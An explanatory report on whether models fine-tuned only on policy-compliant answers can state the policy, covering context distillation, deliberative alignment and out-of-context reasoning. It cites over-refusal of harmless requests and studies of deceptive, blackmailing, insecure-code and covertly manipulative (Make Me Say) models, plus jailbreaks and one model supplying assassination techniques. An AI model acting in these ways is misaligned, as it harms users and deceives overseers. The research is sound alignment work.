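# Whether language models trained only on policy-compliant examples can state the rule behind them

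## Examples, rules and what counts as stating one

Companies that build AI chat assistants write documents describing how the assistants should behave, including what tone to use and which requests to refuse. Such a document may be called a policy, specification or constitution. A developer can train a language model to follow the document without including it in the training data, by using only questions and answers that comply with it. Researchers disagree about whether the model can then put the policy into words, and about how to tell whether it can.

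Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant for medical questions. Its staff write one rule, which tells the assistant not to give doses for prescription medicines and to send the customer to a pharmacist instead. They put the rule into the prompt of a language model, the teacher, and collect its answers to 5,000 questions. Then they train another model, the student, on the questions and answers without the rule. The student now declines to tell a customer how much warfarin to take. If someone asks the student in a new conversation what rule it follows on doses, it might state the pharmacy's rule correctly. It might instead say that it is not a doctor and that people should consult a professional, as almost any chat assistant would, or it might describe a rule that nobody wrote.

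### Training on answers alone

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For each token in a training answer, the procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives that token. Developers often do this only for the answers, not the questions, as in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of what models infer from scattered training data. The model can improve by any internal means that reproduces the answers, so the procedure doesn't require it to learn a rule.

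Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experiments train a LoRA adapter (from "low-rank adaptation") instead. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, in the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*:

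h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the change. Training changes only A and B, which cuts the number of trainable weights from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 16, the number falls from 16.8 million to 131,072. Whatever the student learned from the answers is stored in the adapter, so an experimenter can detach it and ask the original model the same question.

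The pharmacy's procedure is a form of context distillation, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced. Their context C was a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They trained a model to minimize

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, pθ the model in training, and X a piece of text. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it falls to zero when they agree. Training therefore pushes the model without the context toward the predictions that the original model makes with it.

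Askell and colleagues contrasted context distillation with fine-tuning on the context. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict that a text will open with 64, though it does learn to continue a counting sequence that has already begun. In the pharmacy example, fine-tuning on the rule would raise the probability of the sentence that states it. Distilling the rule makes the student answer as if the rule came before the question in its prompt, but never rewards the student for producing the rule.

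In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the procedure in two steps. In synthesis, the teacher answers generated questions with a document in its prompt. In distillation, a new adapter on the frozen model learns, without being given the document, to match the teacher's token probabilities on those answers. Many developers simplify the distillation step by fine-tuning on the teacher's sampled answers. What the student can learn from the answers depends on the questions. *RoDeL* generates its questions from the document, so the answers contain the document's contents. The pharmacy's questions are about medicines, so the student sees only what the rule leads the teacher to do.

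### What the training data gives away

Deleting a rule from the prompt does not remove it from the answers. Training sets differ in how much of the policy survives in them:

| Training data | What it might contain in the pharmacy case | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | "Please ask our pharmacist about that." | Conduct only |
| Answers that give reasons | "Warfarin needs a prescription, so a pharmacist should advise you on the dose." | Part of the rule, in paraphrase |
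| Reasoning traces that quote the policy | Working notes before the answer: "The rule bars doses for prescription medicines. Warfarin is one." | The rule's wording, one case at a time |
| Documents about the policy | A staff article that explains the rule and its purpose | The whole rule |

Examples-only training, in the strict sense, means fine-tuning on prompts and compliant answers without the policy text. Only answers without reasons meet this definition, because answers that give reasons reveal some of the policy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated answers to dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through misconduct. They added an instruction to the prompt when generating the answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described the model as "deeply opposed to deception" and committed to "operating transparently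 within established societal rules and norms". One resulting answer included the sentence "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". A model trained on many such sentences hardly needs to infer the instruction, because the training answers already state much of it.

Developers have a reason to prefer training data that reveals more of the rule. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that merely avoided the misconduct, its misconduct rate in tests fell from 22% to 15%. Training on answers produced under the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

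Reasoning traces come closer to stating the rule, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) deliberately keeps references to the policy in them. Documents come closest. In *Propensities Please* (2026), models typically answered none of the open questions about a planted fact before training, and more than 80% of them after training on two million tokens of synthetic documents. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) combined such documents with distilled answers and reasoning, then added reinforcement learning (training by reward). They used constitutions to teach an open OpenAI model to favor certain cheeses and American companies. When asked why it had made its choice, a model whose constitution justified the rules by American interests cited American outcomes, while a model whose constitution simply assigned the rules cited the constitution. Each model gave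 the motive it had been taught, but the training included documents written from the constitution, so the result doesn't show what bare answers would have achieved.

Even an answer with no added explanation can reveal the rule, because refusals often include the reason for refusing. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Introspection Adapters*, for which they built several hundred models with known behaviors, such as responding like a safety-focused medical expert. For some groups of models, they discarded answers that explicitly mentioned the behavior. For another group, they had a model rewrite the answers to remove the decision rule but keep the decision.

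### Three rules that can come apart

If the pharmacy's 5,000 questions included none about doses of over-the-counter medicines, the student might also refuse to give a dose for ibuprofen, which the pharmacy would have allowed. The source policy, the written rule behind the examples, bars giving doses for prescription medicines. The learned rule, the simplest accurate description of how the student behaves on old and new kinds of input, bars giving any doses. The stated rule is the student's answer when someone asks it for the rule, with no examples in the prompt.

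The answer "I never give doses" correctly describes the student's behavior but not the policy. "I don't give doses for prescription medicines" matches the policy but misdescribes the behavior, since a customer who relied on it would expect help with ibuprofen and get none. A grader who compared this second answer with the written policy would accept it, while one who tested the student's behavior would reject it. Which grader to prefer depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know what the model will do needs the learned rule, while someone trying to reconstruct an unpublished policy from the model needs the source policy.

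Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, judged models' descriptions of rules against the models' behavior. They trained models to label short strings by simple rules, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". Even when a model described a different rule from the intended one, they counted the description as correct if it matched the model's labels on a wide range of ordinary and deliberately altered strings. Experimenters also have to discover a learned rule from behavior, by trying inputs like the ibuprofen question and observing the model's responses, because no document contains the rule.

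*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) applies the same distinctions to commercial models. Mittal argues that a constitution used in training is the designer's document and does not specify what the model has internalized, and that questioning a model reveals only the policy it will state. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests about religious proselytizing, but it complied with the test requests in that category and scored zero for consistency.

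### Ways of asking

An open question, such as "What is your rule on doses?", gives the model the least help. A specific, correct answer is good evidence that the model has the rule in a form it can state. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the rule or may have it but not produce it in response to that wording.

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize a rule. Sherburn and colleagues used both multiple-choice and free-form questions on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, which applied ten of their rules with more than 90% accuracy. In 200 attempts, it never correctly described any of these rules in its own words. When choosing between two descriptions, it beat chance on about half of the ten. The two tests therefore support different conclusions about the same model.

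A rating can show a shift in degree. Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to choose risky gambles and asked it to rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). They also asked for one-word answers. Such questions already specify the relevant dimension, so the model only has to give its position on it. The pharmacy's student could rate its willingness to give doses at 5 out of 100, but that wouldn't show whether it treats ibuprofen differently from warfarin.

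Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model about a property of the output it would produce for a given prompt, such as whether a number would be even or odd. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the prediction with the actual output. For the student, the question would be "If a customer asked you for an ibuprofen dose, would you give one?" Such questions test knowledge of the learned rule at exactly the points where it departs from the source policy, but they do not require the model to put the rule into words. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might compute its answer internally and read the property off that answer, which would let it predict many cases without any general description. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask for something closer to a generalization,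 namely how often the model would behave in a certain way across a category of situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects.

### The baseline guess

If the student states that it refers dose questions to a health professional, it is correct, but a model not trained on the pharmacy's data would probably give the same answer. An answer that a model would give from general knowledge, without having learned the rule, is called the baseline guess. A score counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score of the baseline guess. Mentioning the referral to a health professional is therefore weak evidence that the student learned the rule. Distinguishing prescription from other medicines is stronger evidence, as is naming a pharmacist rather than a doctor.

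The score expected from guessing depends on the question. Sherburn and colleagues set it at 50% for a choice between two descriptions and at 0% for an open description. But chance can be too low a baseline. *Propensities Please* avoids multiple-choice questions because they are often so easy to guess that even the base model beats chance. Similarly, a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time can score 80% at predicting its own continuations by always answering "even", so Binder and colleagues compare each result with the score for always giving the most common answer.

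*Connecting the Dots* taught a model 19 functions under meaningless names, then asked it to define them. Untrained models were a poor baseline because they often refused to answer, which set the bar artificially low. A model asked to define an unknown function may also answer "x + 14" some of the time, whatever its training. The baseline was therefore how often the target definition came up when the model was asked about the wrong names. A model that had learned the 19 definitions, but not which name belongs to which, would score one in 19, or about 5%.

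Blandfort and Pawar ask models to describe themselves, then repeat each question with "capable AI agents in general" in place of "you". In one of their examples, Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it gives in to a user's objection 0% of the time, and gave the same estimate for a capable AI assistant. Shenoy and colleagues use a similar check when they rate self-descriptions, giving only three or four points out of ten to a statement that would be true of any AI, such as "I try to be helpful".

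Privileged access is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same information would lack. Binder and colleagues test for it by training a second model on the first model's behavior and checking which of them predicts that behavior better. An outside model given the pharmacy's 5,000 answers might work out the rule as well as the student does. The student would then have shown no privileged access, but it could still have learned the rule from its training and stated it correctly.

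### Four views

OpenAI says that a model trained on labels alone doesn't see the text of the policy, so it must reverse engineer the desired behavior from examples. *Connecting the Dots* provides evidence that models can nevertheless infer a hidden rule from many training examples and state it without any examples in the prompt. This ability is called inductive out-of-context reasoning, or behavioral self-awareness when the rule concerns the model's own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that what models say about themselves mostly describes AI assistants in general. Shenoy and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model already contains the information about its learned behavior but reports it reliably only with an introspection adapter, a LoRA adapter that they train across many fine-tuned models for this purpose.

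## The view that training on examples loses the policy's text

OpenAI argued for this view in December 2024, when it announced how it had trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Earlier safety-trained models still complied with some malicious requests and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI attributed this partly to those models having to answer immediately, and partly to their having learned from labeled examples instead of from safety standards written in plain language.

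In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and label the ones they prefer, and training favors answers of that kind. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model makes many of these comparisons, guided by a written list of principles. OpenAI objects that training uses only the labels, so "knowledge of the specifications themselves is thereby lost to the model". If the pharmacy worked this way, a labeler with the rule at hand would read two answers about warfarin and mark the one without a dose as better. The student would see only the mark and would have to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". According to OpenAI, this takes more data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly defined.

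Training only on examples gives the student model whole answers, which carry more information than a score. But the answers don't contain the policy's text either, so the objection still applies.

The policy's text is missing from the training data because developers build the data that way. Whether the model also ends up without the rule is a separate question, and the results OpenAI published with its argument don't test it because they measure behavior. OpenAI's o1 handled the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Even as evidence about behavior, the comparison is hard to interpret, because o1 had the advantages of both learning from the policy's text and having time to reason.

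### How deliberative alignment passes the text on

OpenAI calls its alternative deliberative alignment and describes it as the first method to teach a model the text of its safety specifications directly. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums it up as "constitutional AI + chain of thought", where chain of thought means the model's written reasoning. The summary is apt because the model being trained learns the policy from that reasoning.

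OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related request, OpenAI puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and has the model write its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. This is context distillation, except that the reasoning in the training data still discusses the policy.

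In OpenAI's sample, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", concludes that answering would facilitate wrongdoing, and refuses.

Reinforcement learning follows, in which a reward model with access to the policies scores the student's output. At this stage the policy affects the student only through the score, much as in Constitutional AI, so the student has to learn the policy's wording during fine-tuning. OpenAI used the same two stages for GPT-OSS-20B, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). That model's weights are public, so outside researchers can study a model that learned its policy this way.

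OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the wording of its prompts. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, rebuilt the procedure with two small open models and published a template. The template puts the policy after the user's request and instructs the teacher to reflect on the policy by "citing the excerpts of the policy that are relevant", with "policy X says that ..." as a pattern. If the teacher refuses, it must also cite the relevant style guidelines. The student trains on the original request, without the policy or these instructions in its prompt.

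The resulting traces contain much of the policy. One training request is about where to hide a camera to spy on a roommate. The teacher's reasoning cites "Policy Tier 2", the part of the policy that holds the prohibitions, and includes that tier's privacy rule word for word. For comparison, Jin and colleagues paired the same requests with one fixed sentence, "I am sorry, but I cannot comply with the request." A student trained on this sentence learns to refuse the camera request, but the data contain nothing about privacy or tiers.

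The teacher's final answers can also reveal the category of rule, because the policy's style guidelines call for a one-sentence refusal and include an example that ends "as it involves violent crimes".

One published output suggests that the student can reproduce what it was trained on. Jin and colleagues gave a trained model, Deepthought-8B, a request about smuggling rifles from Moldova to the Donbas, with no policy in the prompt. The model cited Policy Tier 2 and refused, but the clause it cited was about weapons of mass destruction, while the researchers' category definitions put illegal weapons trade under non-violent crimes. The model had learned how the policy was organized and what kinds of thing it banned, but it matched the request to the wrong clause.

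### Having the text and following it

OpenAI expects a model given the policy's text to behave better. Jin and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the model. They attacked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, and adding the full policy to the prompt raised the model's harmfulness score from 38 to 64. The score rises as answers to harmful requests become more informative. In one case without any attack, the model analyzed a request for professional hitmen's assassination techniques, classified it as breaking none of the listed rules, and answered it. Deepthought-8B, which reasons before answering, improved with the policy in its prompt, and its score under the same attack fell from 69 to 41.

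The teacher model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, also did poorly. It wrote traces for 5,509 harmful requests with the relevant part of the policy in its prompt, and a strict quality filter kept only 603 of them. A model can evidently fail to follow a rule even when the exact wording is in its prompt, so if a trained model recited a rule correctly, that would be weak evidence that it follows the rule.

The fine-tuning results are more relevant to this report's question, because Jin and colleagues varied the answers but not the requests. They tested two models, each without an attack and under two jailbreak methods. In all six comparisons, training on the fixed refusal produced lower harmfulness scores than training on traces that cited the policy (43 versus 68 for Deepthought-8B under PAIR). But the fixed refusal also made the models much less helpful, because they began refusing harmless requests.

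That outcome fits OpenAI's complaint about badly drawn boundaries, but it is not a fair test of learning from examples. Every training request was harmful, so refusing everything would have fitted the data perfectly. If the set had included harmless questions with helpful answers, as the pharmacy's would, the students would have had some evidence of where to stop refusing.

Jin and colleagues prefer a third kind of training data. They replaced the long policy with a brief instruction to respect social norms and the law, added some illustrative cases, and dropped the request for citations. In the resulting traces, the model reasons from harm and illegality instead of from numbered rules. Models trained on these traces were safer and more helpful than models trained on the policy-citing ones. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that distilling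 explicit safety rules into reasoning creates "a rigid association between rule memorization and refusal". It proposes letting the model decide when to look up the rules.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) further supports OpenAI's view. Its method, policy-conditioned self-distillation, uses the policy to steer the model's own outputs, then trains the model on them. The trained model complied with 88.8% of the requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that look unsafe. Other training methods largely reduced compliance on the same test. *PolicyAlign* takes this as a sign that its method captures the policy's intent better than fitting demonstrations does. Like OpenAI's own results, this result concerns only the model's behavior.

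### GPT-3 and the rules it could not state

An older experiment, mostly done by June 2023, did ask models to state their rules. Sherburn and colleagues built a test set called ArticulateRules, which contains 29 rule functions. These are templates for rules that label strings, such as "starts with the word W" or "contains a digit". Each string consists of five lowercase words or digits.

Ordinary strings can't always show which rule a model is using. For example, only a string containing "DOG" can show whether a model that has learned "contains the word 'dog'" also counts the word in capitals. Sherburn and colleagues therefore wrote 15 kinds of adversarial change to the strings, which include translating the key word ("gato" for "cat"), misspelling it, replacing it with a synonym, and inserting a space in the middle. A model that labels the altered strings correctly is probably using something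 close to the intended rule, although no finite set of strings can prove it.

GPT-3 needed fine-tuning to get that far. Without it, the model exceeded 90% accuracy on only five of the 29 rule functions, but after training on 300 ordinary problems, it did so on 20. The researchers kept the ten on which it made no mistakes and trained it on 500 more problems with altered strings, after which it labeled both kinds of string with at least 95% accuracy. They also tested the model on kinds of alteration left out of training, one at a time. Accuracy stayed above 90% on all ten rules when the omitted alteration was an inserted instruction, on six when it was an inserted space, and on only three when it was Markdown formatting. The learned rules were therefore close to the intended ones but differed on some inputs.

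As noted in the previous section, this model never described any of the ten rules correctly in its own words. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and exceeded 15% on only one. Paraphrased explanations, worked reasoning and different amounts of data didn't help much. Training helped more on the multiple-choice version, where the model went from beating chance on five rules to beating it on nine. The researchers point out that ten rules gave the model little variety to learn from, and say they may not have tried hard enough.

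GPT-4 did far better in the same study, with 72% of its free-form descriptions correct. But it was doing a different task:

| | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the labels | 300 ordinary problems, then 500 altered ones | None |
| Labeled strings in the prompt | 32, all ordinary | 64, half of them altered |
| Rule functions scored | The ten it had learned | The three it labeled best |
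| Correct free-form descriptions | 0% | 72% |

GPT-4 could work out the rule from the evidence in front of it. People can do this too, and the researchers found that 16 labeled strings were enough for a person to identify even the most complex rule. The pharmacy's student has no such list, and GPT-4's score doesn't measure the ability to state a rule from training alone.

GPT-3's score of zero doesn't isolate the effect of training on examples either, because its prompt contained 32 labeled strings. It had learned to apply the rule and could also see evidence for it, yet it couldn't describe it. GPT-3 wasn't much better without the fine-tuning. Given 64 labeled strings, it described its three best rules correctly only 7% of the time, while a smaller model, Curie, did so 1% of the time. Most likely, GPT-3 was bad at putting rules into words whether they came from the prompt or from training.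 If training on examples caused a loss of its own, GPT-3 would have described rules from training worse than rules from the prompt, but it was too weak at describing rules from the prompt for the difference to show. *Connecting the Dots* reported in 2024 that more recent models could state rules learned in fine-tuning without any examples in the prompt.

### Teaching a constitution through documents or conversations

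OpenAI criticized Anthropic's method for passing on only labels, but Anthropic has since moved away from it. Its announcement *Claude's new constitution* says the company began training Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023 and has changed its approach significantly since. Claude now helps write its own training data, some of which is meant to help it "learn and understand the constitution". In May 2026, Anthropic also described Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the content of its specification before further alignment training.

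That same month, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a comparison of two ways to teach the constitution. They had Claude write documents about it in the style of ordinary web text, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. Claude then turned each document into a conversation by inventing a user's question and lightly rephrasing the document as the answer. They trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations and tested what each had learned.

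The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination (making up content), and slightly better on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model picks up most of its knowledge from documents during its original training, and learns from conversations mainly how to use that knowledge. Answers in a conversation might teach it the facts, but might also teach it that the assistant character tends to invent things when a user asks about this topic. The researchers say they don't fully understand the result.

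Both sets of training data contained the constitution's content, so this result doesn't prove that examples teach a policy badly. The prompt for writing the documents asked for direct quotes from the constitution where they made sense, and the conversations rephrased the same material. A conversation in which the assistant explains its values describes the policy. The comparison included no model trained only on examples of following a policy, such as a conversation in which the assistant declines to give a dose for warfarin. It therefore measures which format best teaches a text, and leaves open what a model can learn when the text is absent.

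Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting it. They found that models with better factual recall also did better on open-ended questions about values and on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. This is some evidence against the worry, but it's not conclusive, because the models differed in how much they had read, and more reading could have improved recall and conduct separately. Reinforcement learning also improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions, which the researchers say they can't explain.

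The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when the researchers added conversations in which the assistant gave good answers in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. The wording of the question therefore matters to anyone who wants to learn a model's rule by asking. Asking about "you" comes closer to asking the model to state its rule, because a question about Claude can test what the model knows about a named character, as a question about a historical figure would.

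### Losing the wording without losing the rule

OpenAI is right that training on examples loses the policy's exact wording. Suppose the pharmacy's staff had instead written "Refer questions about prescription doses to a pharmacist and do not answer them yourself." If the teacher had given the same 5,000 answers under this version as under the original, the two training sets would be identical, and so would the students, apart from chance differences in training. Nobody could then tell from a student which sentence the staff had written. The same is true of anything else in a policy that never affects an answer, such as the numbering of its rules or an exception that applies to none of the questions.

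The rule's content, unlike its wording, affects the answers. It is why the student sees a dose for some medicines and a referral for others. A student that answered "I don't give doses for prescription medicines, I send people to the pharmacist" would have learned the rule, whatever words the staff had used. OpenAI's own account is consistent with this, since a model that has to reverse engineer the intended behavior may succeed if it sees enough examples on both sides of the boundary. OpenAI's argument gives a reason to expect this process to be slow and its results imprecise, and the process did go wrong in the models that refused harmless requests after training only on refusals. But the argument gives no reason to think that a model that has worked out the rule couldn't state it.

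## The view that models infer the rule and can put it into words

In June 2024, a month after Sherburn and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could not describe the rules it had learned, *Connecting the Dots* showed that newer models could infer a hidden fact from training examples and then state it. Owain Evans worked on both papers, with different groups. In the second paper, the researchers wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact if a developer deleted every statement of it from the training data but left hints scattered across other documents. A policy kept out of the training data raises the same question, except that here the developer may hope the model succeeds.

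Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in its context window (the text it is processing). In one of his examples, a model names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without writing out any steps. That model combines facts it has already learned, whereas in inductive out-of-context reasoning the model must first extract a fact from its training examples.

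### A hidden fact behind many documents

The formal definition starts from a hidden fact, z. Two procedures turn z into text. One of them, φ_T, writes training documents, and the other, φ_E, writes test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require knowing z. The prompt contains no training documents. If a model fine-tuned on them answers the questions correctly, it must have learned z and applied it to a new kind of task.

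The pharmacy's procedure fits this definition. The rule about doses is z, and the teacher, which answers customers with the rule in its prompt, serves as φ_T. The test questions could include "What is your rule on doses?", which *Connecting the Dots* would call a reflection question because it asks directly for z. Other questions only require the student to use z, such as which of two customers it would send to the pharmacist.

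### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

The Functions task comes closest to asking a model for a rule. The researchers chose 19 simple functions, such as adding 5, multiplying by 3, or testing whether a number is even, and gave each a name of six random letters. A typical training document is a short Python program that imports a function and prints its output for one whole number between −99 and 98, and the model has to supply that output. In one document, the function "kwoats" receives −75 and the answer is −19. The correct definition is division by 4, rounded down, but adding 56 and many other functions would give the same answer. The model can identify the right function only by combining several documents.

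About half of the 96,000 documents were plain input-output pairs of this kind, or roughly 2,500 per function and 13 for each combination of function and input. The other half covered only eight of the functions and had slightly more complicated outputs, such as 17 plus the function's value, or one function applied to the result of another. The remaining eleven functions appeared only in plain pairs. No document contained a function's definition.

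The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with new random names each time. They then imported one function in the prompt and asked what it computes, requesting only a one-line Python definition. They graded the answer by running the model's code on a range of inputs and comparing the results with the true function's, so any formula that worked counted as correct.

The models could define most of the simple functions. For x − 1, which they had seen only in plain pairs, they gave a correct definition about 65% of the time. But they showed no sign of knowing the definition of x + 5, which is equally simple and which they had also seen only in plain pairs. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which suggests they had learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't state which one. The researchers don't know why the two functions differ. The models also struggled with functions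 that combine two steps, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Sometimes the random function name caused an error. When asked about a function called "pyalvt", a model printed the kind of message Python displays for a function object.

To check whether GPT-3.5 succeeded with functions like x − 1 mainly because they were so common in its original training data, the researchers repeated the experiment with additions and subtractions of up to about 1,000. The models could also define functions such as x + 883, which people rarely have reason to write.

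### Why guessing would score one in 19

The baseline for this test comes from asking about the wrong names. To see why it comes to one in 19, suppose p(j | i) is the probability that the model gives definition j when asked about name i. If the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions, then for every name these probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over all 19 names and all 19 definitions gives

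(1/19²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | i) = (1/19²) × 19 = 1/19, or about 5%

The result is the same whichever definitions the model gives most often. If the model sometimes gives an answer outside the list, the total is smaller and the baseline falls below 5%. The baseline also falls if the shuffled names never include the right one, since a model that had learned every pairing would then score zero on it.

This average can hide a bias toward one function, so the researchers also computed the baseline for each function. If GPT-3.5 had been biased toward x − 1, it would have given that answer for the other names too, raising the baseline for x − 1 along with the score.

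### Cities, coins, mixtures and parities

The other four tasks hide different kinds of fact. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Hidden fact | What one document shows | When asked for the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real name of "City 50337" | Its distance or direction from one known city | Names the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | How often a coin lands heads | The result of one flip | Above the baseline, but low |
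| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five functions produce the outputs | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of four to six variables is odd | Gives the right value 80% probability |

In Locations, the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so no document revealed it by mentioning a nearby city. The researchers also added up to 200 kilometers of random error to each distance. The models could also use what they had learned to choose a common food in the hidden city from dishes of neighboring countries, giving the right one 57% probability on average.

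The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 had mistaken Ankara for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. Its bias towards Istanbul outweighed the evidence. The 56% therefore measures performance on cities the model was already inclined to name.

In Coins, a biased coin landed on its favored side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model that can do it has combined evidence from many documents. When asked which figure was right, every model leaned toward 80%. But the models trained on 80% coins leaned further, enough for the researchers to identify the training data of 22 out of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The fine-tuned models contained the information, but someone who only read their answers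 would have misjudged half of them.

The coins also show that a learned rule can differ from the one behind the training data. When a coin landed heads 80% of the time in the training data, the models learned to predict heads with more than 90% probability. A model that accurately reported 90% would have lost marks. When the researchers instead graded the open answers against the probabilities the models had learned, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so they could not tell whether the low scores came from poor self-description or from a distorted rule.

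GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the test questions in all four of these tasks. The researchers did not run Functions on GPT-4 because of the cost. In Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so it was better at using and stating what it had learned. That fits the suspicion that GPT-3 failed in the experiment by Sherburn and colleagues because it was weak at putting rules into words. Larger models did not always do better, though, since on Parity Learning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better at stating the variables' values than the 70-billion-parameter version.

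### Examples in the prompt worked less well

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 relevant documents in its prompt, followed by the same questions, and did not let it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

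This doesn't show that training is generally a better way to convey a rule. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents, the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate learning from training, and a model that could reason in writing would probably have made better use of the prompt. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 at Locations, but prompting still worked less well than fine-tuning.

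The comparison does help explain how the fine-tuned models succeed. GPT-3.5 could not work out the hidden fact even with 200 documents in its prompt, so a fine-tuned model is unlikely to work it out from remembered training documents when someone asks. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that the models probably learn the fact during fine-tuning. If the same holds for the pharmacy's student, its answer to a question about its rule depends on whether training has already formed the rule in a usable way, rather than on a search through 5,000 old answers for a pattern.

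### Models that describe their own habits

In January 2025, Jan Betley, Evans and others extended the method from facts about the world, such as the location of a city, to the model's own behavior, which is what a policy concerns. They called the resulting ability behavioral self-awareness. Later papers describe three of their experiments.

One model learned to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that nothing in the training data labeled either option as risky. The model still later described itself as a risk-taker. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that another model learned to write code with security flaws and afterwards made statements such as "The code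 I write is insecure".

The third experiment used a word game called Make Me Say. The model tries to get the other player to say a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing that it is playing. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models trained on the game which of ten words they were trying to get the user to say, and also asked for a dictionary definition of the word and a film with it in the title. When they reran all three experiments on open models with adapters on every layer, they classified as self-aware all the answers about risk, 82% of those about code, and about 70% of those about the game.

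The game is the most informative of the three for someone interested in policies, because the target word could be almost anything and the model has to recover it from conversations in which it never says the word. "Risky or safe?" and "secure or insecure?" each offer only two possible answers, so a model that has changed at all has a fair chance of choosing the right one.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions change when their behavior changes back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on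 correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked each model whether it was, for instance, good or evil, and harmless or harmful.

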